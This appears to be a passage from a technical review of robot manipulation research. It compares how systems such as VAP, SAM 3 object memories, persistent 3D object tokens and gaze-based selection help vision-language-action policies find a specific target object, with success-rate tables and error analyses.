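An arm often blocks the camera's view of the object it is reaching for. Lee and colleagues tested this situation by hiding the target completely for up to six frames and checking whether SAM 2 found the same object afterwards.

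| Frames hidden | Google Robot: seconds | Target recovered, % | WidowX: seconds | Target recovered, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.8 | 0 | 98.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 2.4 | 94.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 80.2 | 4.0 | 79.0 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 65.5 | 4.8 | 64.0 |

With six hidden frames, task success fell from 62.7 to 35.8 per cent on the Google Robot and from 83.5 to 52.5 per cent on the WidowX. The two robots process images at different rates, and their recovery rates match when compared by the number of hidden frames rather than by seconds. SAM 2 keeps only six recent frames in memory, so one would expect this pattern if the tracker loses the target as views of it drop out. A faster camera would fill that memory much sooner, so the robustness to several seconds of invisibility that Lee and colleagues report may not carry over to faster tracking.

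### When the cameras disagree

VAP chooses and follows the target separately in each camera's view. If the owner's slipper is clearly visible to the front camera but partly hidden from the wrist camera, VAP may tint the owner's slipper in one image and a neighbour's in the other, so the VLA receives two different "red slippers".

Lee and colleagues sorted the failed trials by cause. The last column below is an estimate of how often a marking error caused a trial to fail, calculated by multiplying the two columns before it.

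| Setting | Cameras | Trials that failed, % | Failures from wrong or conflicting masks, % | All trials with such a failure, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Google Robot | 1 | 37.6 | 13.1 | 4.9 |
| Simulated WidowX | 1 | 16.6 | 21.4 | 3.6 |
| Simulated touching tasks | 3 | 38.4 | 59.2 | 22.7 |
| Physical arm | 3 | 31.9 | 50.9 | 16.2 |

In the remaining failures, VAP marked the right object but the arm failed to complete the task. With one camera, these control errors account for most failures, so better recognition would help little. With three cameras, disagreement about the target is the larger problem. The settings also use different objects and tasks, so the number of cameras may not explain the whole difference.

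Errors accumulate as they do in a long search. If each of the three cameras is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in only 73 per cent of cases.

Adding each object's similarity scores across cameras before choosing one could help. Suppose slipper A is the owner's, and its average similarity to the reference images is 0.80 in the front camera and 0.62 in the side camera, where a box hides its pattern. Slipper B scores 0.70 and 0.66. Choosing separately for each camera would mark A in the front image and B in the side image. The summed scores are 1.42 for A and 1.36 for B, so a joint choice would mark A in both images.

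To add the scores, the program must match each slipper in one image to the same slipper in the other. It could match them by appearance or, if it knows exactly where the cameras are, by position in space. Lee and colleagues proposed this step but did not build it, and they warn that a wrong match would make the program select the same wrong object in every camera's image.

### Object memories that a policy learns to use

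Other systems use policies trained to receive information about the target directly. These systems use different robots and tasks, so their success rates aren't comparable with one another or with VAP's. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) introduces a benchmark for personalised manipulation, which may make such comparisons easier.

Meng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation*, store what they call a persistent memory of each object for SAM 3. SAM 3 normally turns a phrase such as "red can" into a short series of tokens, each a list of 256 numbers, and outlines whatever fits them. The team leaves SAM 3 unchanged and learns one matrix *W* per object, which adjusts every token *c*ₖ in the phrase:

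*m*ₖ = *c*ₖ*W*

At first, *W* leaves the tokens unchanged, so training starts from the general meaning of "red can". The owner takes up to 60 phone photos of the can on a plain background. A program cuts the can out and pastes it into pictures with other stored objects. In each round of training, 256 pictures contain the target and 64 do not, which trains the memory to reject the other cans. Training takes about 15 minutes per object on a fast graphics processor, and the robot can then reuse the adjusted tokens *m*ₖ.

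The team tested this on 30 objects in four categories: cans, cups, lids and boxes. In cluttered pictures, SAM 3 found the named object 59.1 per cent of the time with an ordinary description and 85.3 per cent with the memory. When the object was absent, it correctly reported nothing 85.6 per cent of the time with the description and 92.5 per cent with the memory. In many of these cases, the requested object was from a different category than those in view, so errors between similar cans may be more common than the average error rate. The test pictures came from the robot's wrist camera and had new backgrounds, so they differed more from the reference photographs than the pictures in VAP's physical trials did.

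The policy receives the position of a box around the target, SAM 3's features from inside the target's outline, and the same information about the place where the object should go, rather than the whole camera image. Meng and colleagues compared this with Diffusion Policy, a standard network for generating movements, which normally receives the full images. Both versions learned from 120 demonstrations for each of three tasks. The standard version succeeded in 38 of 90 trials and the version with object memory in 85.

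Only a third of those trials placed similar objects beside the target. In these, the policies without object memory succeeded 13 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the policy and task, while those with it still had high success rates. In another test, the robot had to handle objects that had not appeared in the policy's demonstrations, with the demonstrated object beside them as a distractor. After switching to the new object's memory, the robot succeeded in 28 of 30 trials with no retraining of the policy.

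Learned tokens can therefore guide an arm. These tokens direct a network trained to outline objects, unlike the token that Lee and colleagues copied into a VLA. The policy receives only that network's output, so it never has to interpret the new name.

A memory of this kind identifies a product, such as one brand and flavour of juice, so it can't tell two identical cans apart. It also fails when the distinguishing marks are out of view, such as when the camera shows only the top of a can. The policy receives no information about other objects, so it may be less able to avoid hitting them.

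### Storing each object's position

Ren, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA*, give the policy a record of where each object is in three dimensions. Each record, called a "persistent 3D object token", contains the object's role, such as target or destination, and 33 numbers that describe its position, size, visibility and relations to other things, such as its distance from the robot's hand. The system can store up to eight objects at a time. SAM 3 outlines them, a depth camera measures their positions, and the system updates the tokens after each short series of movements. A separate program uses the same records to check, for example, whether a ball is in the basket, and makes the robot try again if it isn't.

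On a humanoid robot, this raised success over eight tasks from 39 to 71 of 80 trials. In one of those tasks, stacking three cups, success rose from 1 to 8 of 10 trials. The researchers also tested each part of the system separately on four of the tasks, with 40 trials per version. The original VLA succeeded 15 times, the VLA with only the check 22 times, the VLA with only the tokens 31 times, and the full system 34 times. The exact positions provided by the tokens evidently helped more than the chance to retry provided by the check.

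Much of this gain comes from more accurate movement. According to Ren and colleagues, the original VLA often interpreted the request correctly but misaligned a cup or dropped a ball outside the basket. With distractors added, the original VLA succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the full system in 9, a difference too small to show that the full system is better at identifying objects.

The records keep the object's role, the phrase that describes it and its measurements, but no embedding of its appearance. If the robot's hand blocked the view and SAM 3 then outlined a different cup that fits the same phrase, the system could store that cup's position under "target". The token would then lead the hand to the wrong cup. A designer could prevent some of these errors by checking each update against reference images.

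### Choosing an object by looking at it

A person standing beside the robot can indicate the target by looking at it, without photographs or a description. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the person wears glasses that track their gaze. When the person says a keyword, SAM 3 outlines the object they are looking at in the glasses' view. The system then outlines the objects in the robot's view, compares their DINOv3 features with those of the chosen object, and selects the closest match. SAM 3 tracks that object until the person says the keyword again.

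The system indicates the chosen object to the policy by drawing a coloured contour around it in the robot's image and by sending its position and embedding directly to the part of the network that generates movements. The instruction can then be as general as "hand over the outlined object". Unlike VAP's VLA, this policy trains on demonstrations that contain the contours.

Zuo and colleagues tested the contour in the image and the direct input to the network, separately and together, on a task in which the robot had to put the right piece of bread into the right bowl. The robot succeeded in 17 of 60 trials with neither, 34 with the contour alone, 40 with the direct input alone, and 55 with both. Each input evidently helps even when the other is present.

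Over ten tasks that required choosing an object, the robot using the gaze system reached for the intended one in 93.0 per cent of trials and completed the task in 89.0 per cent. The same base model with a specific verbal description reached for the intended object in 33.6 per cent. ControlVLA, which uses the description to find and outline the object, did so in 68.0 per cent. The gaze system had more information in these comparisons, because a person pointed out the intended object during the trial. In trials with cups whose patterns were easy to describe, RoboGround, which also works from a description, chose correctly in 96 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the gaze system.

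Live selection also lets the person change their mind. When the target changed after the arm had started moving, the gaze system completed the task in 14 of 30 trials. ControlVLA did so in 5 and RoboGround in 4, even though both received the updated target.

Gaze doesn't fully solve the problem of identical objects. The person's glasses show which of two identical cups they mean, but the system finds that cup in the robot's view by its appearance, and both cups match equally well. The system could follow the person's line of sight to the right cup if it had the positions of the glasses and the robot's camera in the room. Zuo and colleagues designed their matching step to work without that calibration, which makes the system easier to set up but prevents it from using the cups' locations to tell them apart.
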